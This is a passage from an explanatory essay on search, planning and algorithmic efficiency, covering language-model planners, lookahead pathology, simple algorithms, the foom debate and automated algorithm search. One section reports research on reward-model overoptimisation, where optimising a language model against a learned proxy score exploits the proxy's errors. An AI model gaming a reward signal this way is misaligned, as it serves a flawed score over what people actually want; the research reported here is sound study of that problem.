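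He rated the programs on the Elo scale from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Until a program approached perfect play, ten times more training compute raised its rating by about 500 points. A program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two games in three. Perfect play took seven times more compute for each extra row and column on the board.

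To measure the trade-off between training and search, Jones varied the search on the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. He found that ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less search at the same playing strength. This was possible until the search was down to a single position, which leaves the network playing on its own.

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because he had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. His explanation was that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. Whether more training reduces total compute depends on how much the program will play. By his figures, increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original amount and cuts search compute by fourteen fifteenths. This reduces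 the total only if the program would otherwise have used at least nearly ten times its original training compute on search.

Later work supports the regularity but provides less evidence about the rate of exchange. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, and that larger networks played better. They calculated that if the same law held for Go, chess and shogi, DeepMind could have got better results from the same training compute with networks up to 100 times larger. They were unsure that it held, since those games are much larger and have different rules. A larger network also takes longer to evaluate each position in the search, which matters when there is a time limit. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a more flexible curve to Jones's search data and accurately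 predicted the strength of larger searches from that of smaller ones. Jones trained every network with a search of 64 positions, so his data do not show what happens when the search during training also changes.

### Language models as planners

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, can also produce plans. The user describes the problem in writing, and the model writes out a sequence of actions. Until recently, these models were bad at this, even on simple tasks.

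In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with LAMA and two winners from the 2023 planning competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. They later updated the paper with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, running a lift and delivering packages. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Each language model had one attempt per task and could not use other software. A separate program, VAL, checked the language models' plans, and any valid plan counted.

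The researchers also replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string to remove any clues the names provided. This makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Solved with names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
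| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven tasks is small for a test with one attempt per task, and its performance against the other systems varied widely by domain. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. It solved 16 tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The language models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions.

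The models may have been trained on similar problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains even with scrambled names. But it never recognised the other four, and scrambling the names there reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven in total. In the block-stacking domain, it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This method always works and needs hardly any search, although the plan may be longer than necessary.

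The classical planners used far less compute. They ran on one processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the planners used orders of magnitude less energy and running time. Their results are therefore evidence that language models can now plan, but not that they plan efficiently. They also say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage in finding optimal plans, which their test did not require.

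The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the rules. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) ran Fast Downward as A* with admissible heuristics under a three-minute limit and counted valid plans. The classical planner therefore had to find an optimal plan, while a language model got credit for any plan that worked. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with Fast Downward in five domains and concluded that the models needed to be combined with classical planners to be reliable. One way to combine them is to have the language model write the planner's heuristic.

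### When deeper search makes decisions worse

The argument's first premise is that more effective search finds better plans. This is almost true by definition if the planner can score every plan exactly and keeps the best, because examining more plans can never make the best one found worse. A game program that stops searching before the end of the game has no such guarantee, because the scores it compares are estimates, even though its goal of winning is exact.

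Suppose a game offers two moves in every position, and each position is either won or lost for the player to move. In a won position, exactly one move wins. A heuristic has a 10 percent chance of misjudging each position, and its errors are independent. A program applies the heuristic to the positions at the bottom of its search, then works back to the top by *minimax*, in which each player chooses the move that is best for them.

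With a search one ply deep, a lost position leads only to positions that are won for the opponent. If the heuristic misjudges either of them, the program thinks it has found a winning move. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. In a won position, the chance of missing the win is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent. Repeating the calculation at greater depths gives these error rates:

| Depth in plies | Lost position judged won | Won position judged lost |
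|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% |
| 6 | 35% | 38% |
| 10 | 36% | 58% |

At ten plies, the program examines 1,024 positions for each evaluation. It classifies 42 percent of won positions as won, but it also classifies 36 percent of lost ones as won, which is barely better than guessing.

Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that in an infinite class of games, deeper search makes decisions more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. This effect, called *lookahead pathology*, surprised researchers because deeper search had reliably made chess programs stronger.

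Most explanations for the difference rely on structure that the toy game lacks. In chess, neighbouring positions usually have similar values, so the heuristic's errors are not independent. Real games can also end early, which gives the search some exact results. In the 1980s, Abramson tested this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by running a program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse with the function that detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that detected them at various depths.

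Pathology occurs in real games, but usually only in some parts of a game. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. It was worst when there were many possible moves each turn, neighbouring positions had little similarity and the heuristic had few distinct values.

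This problem can also occur in MCTS. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that a move other than the best one throws away a win. They ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 trials on 500 games for each combination of settings. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and a large exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha–beta had the same problem, particularly at rates of 0.7 or more.

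They estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9. This does not make chess pathological, because the rate varies between positions, while the artificial games kept it fixed. They recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on UCT in a new domain.

In problems without an opponent, the choice of heuristic may also protect against pathology. According to *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on pathology in pathfinding, Mitja Luštrek showed in small artificial search trees that pathology does not arise if the heuristic is admissible and consistent, meaning that its estimate never falls by more than the cost of a step. The evidence conflicts, however, because Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko found that pessimistic heuristics, which err in the opposite direction, prevented pathology in the 8-puzzle.

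### Over-optimising a learned score

Sometimes nobody can write the goal as a formula. Developers of language models want helpful answers, so they train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This optimisation can exploit any error in the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much damage this does in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of what people want. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

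They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so it searches a random sample of plans. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers. They measured how far each method moved from the original model's behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

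With d as the square root of this divergence, the average gold score relative to the original model was close to

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Early on, the gold score rises in proportion to d, or nearly so. It later peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the whole gain has gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit to data they already had.

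Best-of-n over-optimises slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, the formula implies that it would fall back to zero at about n = 5 million. A more efficient optimiser could cause the same drop with much less compute.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar answers. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and then give high scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. Random error alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above average on the proxy would then score, on average, one point above average on the gold standard. More optimisation would still raise the gold score,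 but only by half as much as the proxy score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact form is less certain than its rise and fall.

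The first premise holds in these experiments if the planner's fixed goal is the proxy score, since more optimisation kept raising that score. If the goal is what the gold model measures, the premise holds only until the gold model's score peaks. A more efficient search algorithm reaches and passes that peak sooner.

### Better evaluators and limits on optimisation

One reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the search. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of β and a higher peak. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same proxy gave less benefit but did not make over-optimisation worse.

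Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model on the kinds of answers the language model now gives. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the optimisation into k such rounds adds β d ln k to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested.

Better data may have slowly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed values. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as

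√min(ln M, K)

If the data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to its fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion. More optimisation cannot make up for missing data, because the limit applies to any method of choosing answers. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

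They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M fitted the peak gold score closely, and far better than M or the square root of M did. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well, which would mean somewhat faster but still slow growth.

Another response is to stop optimising before the peak. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early. Stopping early avoids the decline, but the developer has to know when to stop. Both sets of experiments used the gold model to find the peak, and a developer who had the gold model would not need a proxy. The formula by Aouad and colleagues at least suggests how the limit should change as the amount of data grows. Other researchers combine several reward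 models or use deliberately pessimistic scores, so that an answer is not chosen because of one model's mistake. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

It also helps if the finished plan can be checked exactly. A program can add up the length of a tour or, as VAL does, follow a plan step by step to see whether it reaches the goal. A bad heuristic can still slow the search on such problems, but the check will reject any invalid plan.

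## Whether efficient algorithms tend to be short

The argument's fourth premise is that efficient methods are usually simple, so somebody may find one suddenly. Whether alpha–beta pruning fits this premise depends on what "simple" means. It can be added in one line of code, and that line can be worth nearly 20 doublings of hardware. But Turing and Shannon both missed it, and the function that scores positions in a strong chess program may be far longer than the search that uses it.

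### Four meanings of "simple"

People call an algorithm simple for at least four reasons:

- Its central idea is short enough to explain in a few sentences.
- Its program is short, so it has a short description length.
- It has few *learned parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights in a neural network.
- It is easy to discover.

Premise 4 depends on ease of discovery, but most of the evidence for it concerns short ideas and short programs.

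An algorithm can be simple to write down but produce a complex result. DeepMind's pseudocode for AlphaZero's training procedure is a few hundred lines long, though running it takes what the blog post *Truth From Zero?* calls "copious hardware". The resulting network has more than 20 million parameters, which nobody could work out by thinking about chess.

The trained network also has a short description length. AlphaZero learns only from its own games, so a program containing the training procedure, the rules and the starting value of the random number generator could in principle recreate every parameter. But that program would have to play tens of millions of games first, while a program that lists the parameters is thousands of times longer and can play well immediately. A short description is therefore not enough for premise 4, because the algorithm must also take little compute to run,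 including any training.

### Short algorithms that save a lot of work

Computer science has many algorithms that are short and save an enormous amount of work. These four are among the best known:

| Algorithm | Central idea | Work saved |
|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, for putting a list in order | Pick an item, move smaller items before it and larger ones after it, then do the same to each part | About 25 million comparisons for a million items, instead of 500 billion if the program compares every pair |
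| Fast Fourier transform, for splitting a signal into frequencies | Transform the odd-numbered and even-numbered samples separately, then combine the results | About 50,000 times fewer steps for a million samples |
| Backpropagation, for training neural networks | Work backwards from the network's error to find how much each weight contributed | The cost of a few runs of the network, instead of a million runs to test a million weights one at a time |
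| Simplex method, for linear programming | Move from one corner of the region of allowed plans to a better neighbouring corner until there is none | Usually visits a tiny fraction of the corners, though not in the worst case |

Each of these fits on a page in its basic form, and the savings in the first three rows grow with the size of the problem.

MiniSat is a more recent example, and closer to planning. It solves the *satisfiability problem* (SAT), which asks whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson released it in 2003. By their count, the first version had just over 600 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and contained all the main features of the best solvers of the time. When its choices lead to a contradiction, MiniSat works out which choices caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination.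 It can then skip every other assignment that contains the same combination.

MiniSat was short, but the methods behind it took four decades to find. The basic search dates from 1962, and researchers added learning from contradictions in the 1990s. Eén and Sörensson then wrote a clean version of this earlier work. Carl Friedrich Gauss used the idea behind the fast Fourier transform in about 1805, but it became widely known only after James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965.

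The versions in everyday use are also longer than those in textbooks. A basic quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot needs about n²/2 comparisons to sort a list of n items that is already in order. Standard libraries add code to prevent this. The best SAT solvers now have tens of thousands of lines.

### Solvers that accumulate techniques

Integer programming gives the clearest evidence against premise 4. The branch and bound pseudocode given earlier is about ten lines long, but SCIP, a solver with public source code, has hundreds of thousands of lines. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX also combine many techniques. They remove redundant constraints, derive several families of cutting planes, look for symmetries and run dozens of heuristics to find good plans early.

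There are so many techniques because problems differ in structure. In the earlier example of 41 items that each weighed 2 kg, one extra constraint saved hundreds of billions of steps. That constraint doesn't help when the weights have no common factor, and such a problem may need another technique. Researchers have measured the speed-ups in detail, and vendors keep adding techniques because the speed-ups are large.

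The length of SCIP's code is only an upper limit on the algorithm's description length, because a much shorter program might do the same job. No general procedure can calculate the true minimum. Somebody might replace SCIP's many kinds of cutting plane with one general rule, as MiniSat replaced longer solvers with 600 lines, but nobody has done so despite a strong commercial incentive.

### Algorithms that are faster only in theory

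The algorithm with the lowest known growth rate for a problem is often complicated. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications of half-size blocks are enough, instead of eight. Repeating this within each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. Strassen's method is short, and programmers sometimes use it for large matrices.

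Researchers have since reduced the exponent to about 2.37, using much more elaborate constructions. Their constant factors are so large that these methods would be slower than the school method on any matrix that a real computer could store. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan call such algorithms *galactic*. They are evidence against premise 4 only if "efficient" refers to the growth rate, because the shorter methods run faster on real problems.

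A recent result on shortest paths lies in between. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm, published in 1959, finds the shortest route from one junction in a road network to every other. It always deals with the nearest remaining junction next, so it sorts the junctions by distance. Sorting n junctions by comparing distances takes about n log n steps. On *sparse* networks, where each junction has only a few roads, this was the best growth rate anyone had achieved for methods that only add and compare distances.

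In 2025 Ran Duan and four colleagues published an algorithm that takes about m (log n)^(2/3) steps, where m is the number of roads. It avoids a complete sort by dividing the junctions into bands by distance. Within each band, it runs a few rounds of a simpler method to find a few junctions that many shortest routes pass through, and it keeps only those in order. The idea can be explained in a paragraph, but the program is much longer than Dijkstra's and was published 66 years later.

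If the constant factors were equal, the new algorithm would be faster on sparse networks by a factor of about (log n)^(1/3). With logarithms to base 2, this is less than 3 for ten million junctions. A factor of 10 would require 2¹⁰⁰⁰ junctions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Lucas Castro, Thailsson Clementino and Rosiane de Freitas later implemented the algorithm and compared it with Dijkstra's on random networks and real road maps. Dijkstra's was faster at every size they tried, up to tens of millions of junctions. A better implementation might narrow the gap, but there is little to gain. The result supports premise 3 by showing that even a textbook algorithm can be improved, but it does not support premise 5, because the improvement is worth less than two doublings of hardware speed at any realistic size.

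### Evidence from brains and genomes

These examples solve narrow problems, but defenders of premise 4 are mostly interested in general intelligence. Salamon and colleagues looked for evidence in evolution. They argue that if intelligence were a collection of special tricks, adding more of the same brain tissue should not help much. But studies have found that brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in cephalopods (such as octopuses), crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is relatively easy to invent.

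They also report evidence on the other side. The first nervous systems may have required an extremely unlikely coincidence. Humans are good at seeing and finding their way, which their ancestors needed, but struggle with long mental arithmetic. This suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general thinking skill.

The evidence from brain size supports premise 4 but weakens premise 5. An animal with more of the same circuits has more hardware, so if this made some animals cleverer, much of the gain came from hardware.

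Salamon and colleagues found the record of AI similarly mixed. They cite Bayesian networks, a general method for reasoning with probabilities, as a broad innovation, and Google's PageRank as a special-case trick. PageRank is very short, though. It scores each web page by the scores of the pages that link to it, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. A collection of special-purpose algorithms can therefore be long because it contains many algorithms, even if each one is short.

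*Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, tries to estimate the complexity of the brain. With ten numbers for each of its 100 trillion connections, a description of the brain's wiring would take about 70 quadrillion bits, far more than the genome can hold. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million positions, each worth two bits. If half of this difference concerns the brain, that half amounts to 125 million bits, or about 30 times the text of the King James Bible. That is too much for one person to understand, but perhaps not for a large group.

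Nielsen warns that the figures are rough and that the key to intelligence may lie in what humans share with chimpanzees. The whole human genome has about six billion bits, nearly 50 times his estimate. A genome is also more like AlphaZero's training procedure than its trained network, since it specifies a brain that has to learn for years.

Nielsen finds the other evidence inconclusive too. In an experiment reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a rough version of the structures found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond to lights. This suggests that different parts of the brain learn by common principles, although the tests measured only very crude vision. By contrast, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, pointed to the brain's hundreds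 of distinct regions and argued that intelligence comes from diversity, not from a single principle. Nielsen replies that different regions could still arise from shared principles.

He doubts that anybody will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements AI, but he thinks researchers should act as if one exists, because optimists try more things. That may be a good way to choose research projects, but it doesn't justify forecasting a sudden discovery. He also likes the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark that some developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away". In that case, each idea would be simple, but the whole collection would be very hard to find.

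The roboticist Hans Moravec, writing on Edge, suggested why efficient programs might be especially hard to find. A programmer could copy the brain's function in small pieces, such as the circuits that detect edges in an image, or replace much larger pieces with something that does the same job. Replacing larger pieces leaves more freedom in how to do the job, so the program may need less compute, but the programmer must also search more possible programs. Moravec thought that human-like intelligence might be possible on the computers of his day, but that devising the most efficient programs might be "superhumanly difficult", though he said that nobody knew. If he is right about the trade-off, the programs that save the most compute are the least likely to be found suddenly.

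### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for simple methods in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He says that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which always helps at first, but that progress later stalls and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

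He gives four examples. Deep search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Search and learning from self-play had similar success in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of detecting edges and shapes.

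Sutton's view partly supports premise 4, because he wants researchers to build in only the methods that discover things, and these methods can be short. But he does not expect the resulting system to be simple. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and expects learning to capture this complexity because people cannot write it down. AlphaZero, for example, has a short training procedure and a large network.

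Sutton's explanation for why general methods win also counts against the idea that algorithms can replace hardware. Suppose one chess program contains a lot of expert knowledge and gains 50 rating points whenever compute grows tenfold, while another uses a general method and gains 150, but starts 80 points behind. After one tenfold increase in compute, the general method is 20 points ahead. If hardware had stopped improving, it would have stayed behind. In Sutton's examples, the best algorithm is the one that gains the most from additional hardware, so better algorithms make hardware more valuable. His account also implies that, with a fixed amount of compute, the more complicated program may be the better choice.

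The essay is a short historical argument without measurements, and its examples rely more on built-in knowledge of the task than the slogan suggests. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, had special chess chips and thousands of hand-designed features for judging positions. Sutton notes that vision networks still have convolution built in, which means they look for the same patterns everywhere in an image. This is knowledge about images, though of a very general kind.

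Scale may also matter less in some periods than in others. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. New ideas would then matter more again, but they would not necessarily be short.

### Insight or accumulated content

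*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a dispute that the two began on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to make the difference between weak AI and superhuman AI. Robin Hanson, an economist, thought that capability comes mostly from accumulated *content*, meaning the large stock of knowledge, skills and small improvements that a system contains.

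Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these insights did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was that Engelbart's team was slow to use its output to improve itself, while an AI could do this quickly.

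Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, as support for his view. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he notes that it used one network where the earlier AlphaGo had two, and that it became superhuman after three days of self-play, without needing human games or centuries of human Go knowledge. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

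*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom*, a retrospective on the debate, compares their predictions with what happened and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts that Hanson had thought promising. But he had also estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps one from 1996. Someone who believed this would have been very surprised that AI progress in the following years depended on rapidly growing compute. A commenter on the retrospective replied that researchers in 2008 would have made quick progress if they had known the right algorithms, but nobody can test this.

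The retrospective does not name a winner on simplicity, because a design can rest on a few insights and still be complicated. Rockets are complicated, for example, even though a few principles explain how to steer them. Language models are ambiguous in the same way. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training small language models, has about 600 lines in its two main files, though it relies on a large software library. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but only by training on about nine billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of text from the web. Yudkowsky can cite the short code as support for his view, and Hanson can cite the amount of text it needs. Unlike AlphaZero, the model cannot be recreated from a short program alone, because recreating it also requires the text or some compressed form of it.

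### Counting short programs

Some people find premise 4 attractive because there are so few short programs. There are 2ʲ strings of exactly j bits, so the number of programs with at most k bits is no more than

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Each additional bit of length roughly doubles the number of possible programs, so programs at least 100 bits shorter than a given limit make up less than one in 10³⁰ of all programs within that limit.

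The counting argument shows that short programs are rare, but not that efficient programs are among them. If the same fraction of programs were efficient at every length, almost no efficient programs would be short. Many short programs, including exhaustive search, are also useless in practice. To get from the counting argument to premise 4, we need a separate reason to think that efficient programs are concentrated among the short ones.

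One possible reason for efficient algorithms to be short is that many real problems share structure that a short program can exploit. For example, dynamic programming works on any problem where different sequences of steps lead to the same state. Salamon and colleagues similarly argue that no learning method can do better than others on every possible problem, so a generally useful method can exist only if the problems people care about have regularities in common. Counting programs cannot establish that real problems share such regularities, because that depends on what the world is like.

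In some cases, making a program longer clearly makes it faster. Chess programs can almost instantly look up the result of any position with seven or fewer pieces in a set of tables that takes up more than 16 terabytes. A short program can calculate the same results, but it needs a great deal of compute.

Short programs are also too numerous to be easy to find. If each line carries 30 bits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible ten-line programs, too many to try one by one. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter designed search procedures that test programs in a cleverer order, but the constants in their guarantees are impractically large.

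### Algorithms that people can understand

Famous short algorithms are also a biased sample of efficient algorithms. Researchers mostly find algorithms they can understand, and teachers choose the ones that fit into a lecture. If there were 1,000 efficient algorithms, 100 of them short, and researchers found half of the short ones and 1 percent of the long ones, they would know 50 short algorithms and 9 long ones. About 85 percent of the known algorithms would be short, compared with 10 percent of those that exist.

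This bias matters less if we're asking what a person might discover next. If someone suddenly finds a much better planning algorithm, it will probably be short, because people rarely think of long programs in one go. But we can't infer from the history of quicksort and alpha–beta how many such discoveries remain.

Developers can train a neural network without first understanding the algorithm it learns, and the most capable networks have enormous numbers of parameters. But these networks are also a biased sample, because standard training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size the developer has already chosen. It would not return a ten-line program even if one existed. A fairer test would automatically search programs of many lengths and score each on how well it works and how much compute it uses.

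## Automated search for better algorithms

If good algorithms are short, a computer might find them by trying programs. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to do this with a guaranteed limit on the total running time. His method is far too slow to use, but researchers have recently had some success with a version in which a language model suggests which programs to try.

### Levin's universal search

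Levin's method works on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a tour of forty towns that is shorter than 500 km. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks everything they output, here by adding up the distances in each proposed tour. It cannot give infinitely many programs equal time, so it gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time. The search stops when a program outputs a tour that passes the check.

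Suppose some program of l bits finds such a tour in t steps, and checking it takes v steps. Levin search then finishes within about

2ˡ × (t + v)

steps. The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the program but not on the number of towns. Levin search therefore has the same growth rate as the best program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that program. Levin describes it as optimal up to a constant factor for any search problem. If a polynomial-time method for finding short tours exists, Levin search already finds them in polynomial time.

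The problem is the size of the constant, 2ˡ, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. If that program takes one second to run, Levin search could take 4 × 10²² years. At the 30 bits per line assumed earlier, 100 bits is about three lines of code. A computer 1,000 times faster could reach programs ten bits longer in the same time, which is a third of a line, because Levin search is in effect an exhaustive search with a branching factor of two.

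Reusing old solutions shortens the search. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a system that builds new programs out of code that solved earlier problems. In its experiments, this made universal search 1,000 times faster, the same speedup as would come from shortening the target program by ten bits.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Some problems have no check that is much quicker than solving them. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, dealt with this by looking for proofs instead. His algorithm starts with any correct method for the problem, however slow, and does three jobs at once:

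1. With 10 percent of its time, it lists all proofs in a fixed formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answers as the slow method and never exceeds a certain time bound.
2. With another 10 percent, it calculates these time bounds for the current input and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on. It switches whenever it has found a better program, and stops when one finishes.

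Let p be any program that has such a proof, and let tₚ(x) be its time bound on input x. Hutter showed that his algorithm takes at most

5 tₚ(x) + dₚ × (time to calculate tₚ(x)) + cₚ

steps, where dₚ and cₚ do not depend on the input. The repeated doubling wastes up to a factor of four, and running programs for only 80 percent of the time raises this to five.

The constant cₚ covers the search for the proof, and it roughly doubles with every bit of the proof's length. If the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of text, cₚ is more than 10³⁰² steps. Proofs about useful programs would be much longer. Hutter points out that the algorithm could keep its list of proofs and search only once, but no computer could complete that search.

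Both results prove that a short program can match the growth rate of algorithms nobody has found. For example, nobody knows whether any method can multiply two n × n matrices in about n² log n steps. If one exists and can be proved to work that fast, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long on large enough matrices. But those matrices must be so large that 10³⁰² steps hardly matter, and no planner will ever face a problem of that size.

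Hutter also proved that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest, again ignoring constants and programs without proofs. He gets this short, fast program by putting the shortest correct program, which may be extremely slow, inside the algorithm above. The combination is short because it has no faster methods built in and has to search for them while it runs, so the result doesn't establish premise 4, that efficient methods are usually simple.

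The restriction to programs with proofs also matters because, as Manuel Blum showed in 1967, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. Salamon and colleagues cite both Hutter and Blum, and caution that such theory does not settle whether an equally general algorithm could run on realistic hardware, or whether it would be simple. Hutter wondered whether searching for the best growth rate would typically lead to programs that are slow on problems of practical size. The examples he had seen suggested it would, though he thought this might only reflect "our inability to do better".

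### Using a language model to propose changes

Levin search spends nearly all its time on useless programs because it ranks programs only by length. A language model trained on human-written code can generate much better candidates. If the model proposes a particular useful change once in 1,000 attempts, the search needs about 1,000 attempts to find it, however long the change is.

Working in small steps saves even more attempts. Suppose a better algorithm requires fifteen changes, each of which takes about 1,000 attempts to find. If each change improves the program's score on its own, the search can keep it and look for the next, so it needs about 15,000 attempts in total. If the score improves only when all fifteen are in place, the search needs about 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, attempts.

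Early systems worked on very small programs. DeepMind's AlphaDev, published in 2023, used reinforcement learning to choose processor instructions one at a time and found slightly faster routines for sorting a few items. FunSearch, from the same year, used a language model to rewrite a single Python function. Google DeepMind (2025) describes it as the first demonstration that language models could help discover new, provably correct results on an open scientific problem. FunSearch needed millions of attempts to evolve 10 to 20 lines of code.

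Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, and for which thousands of attempts are enough. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database, along with some other good programs for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
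3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to remove and its replacement.
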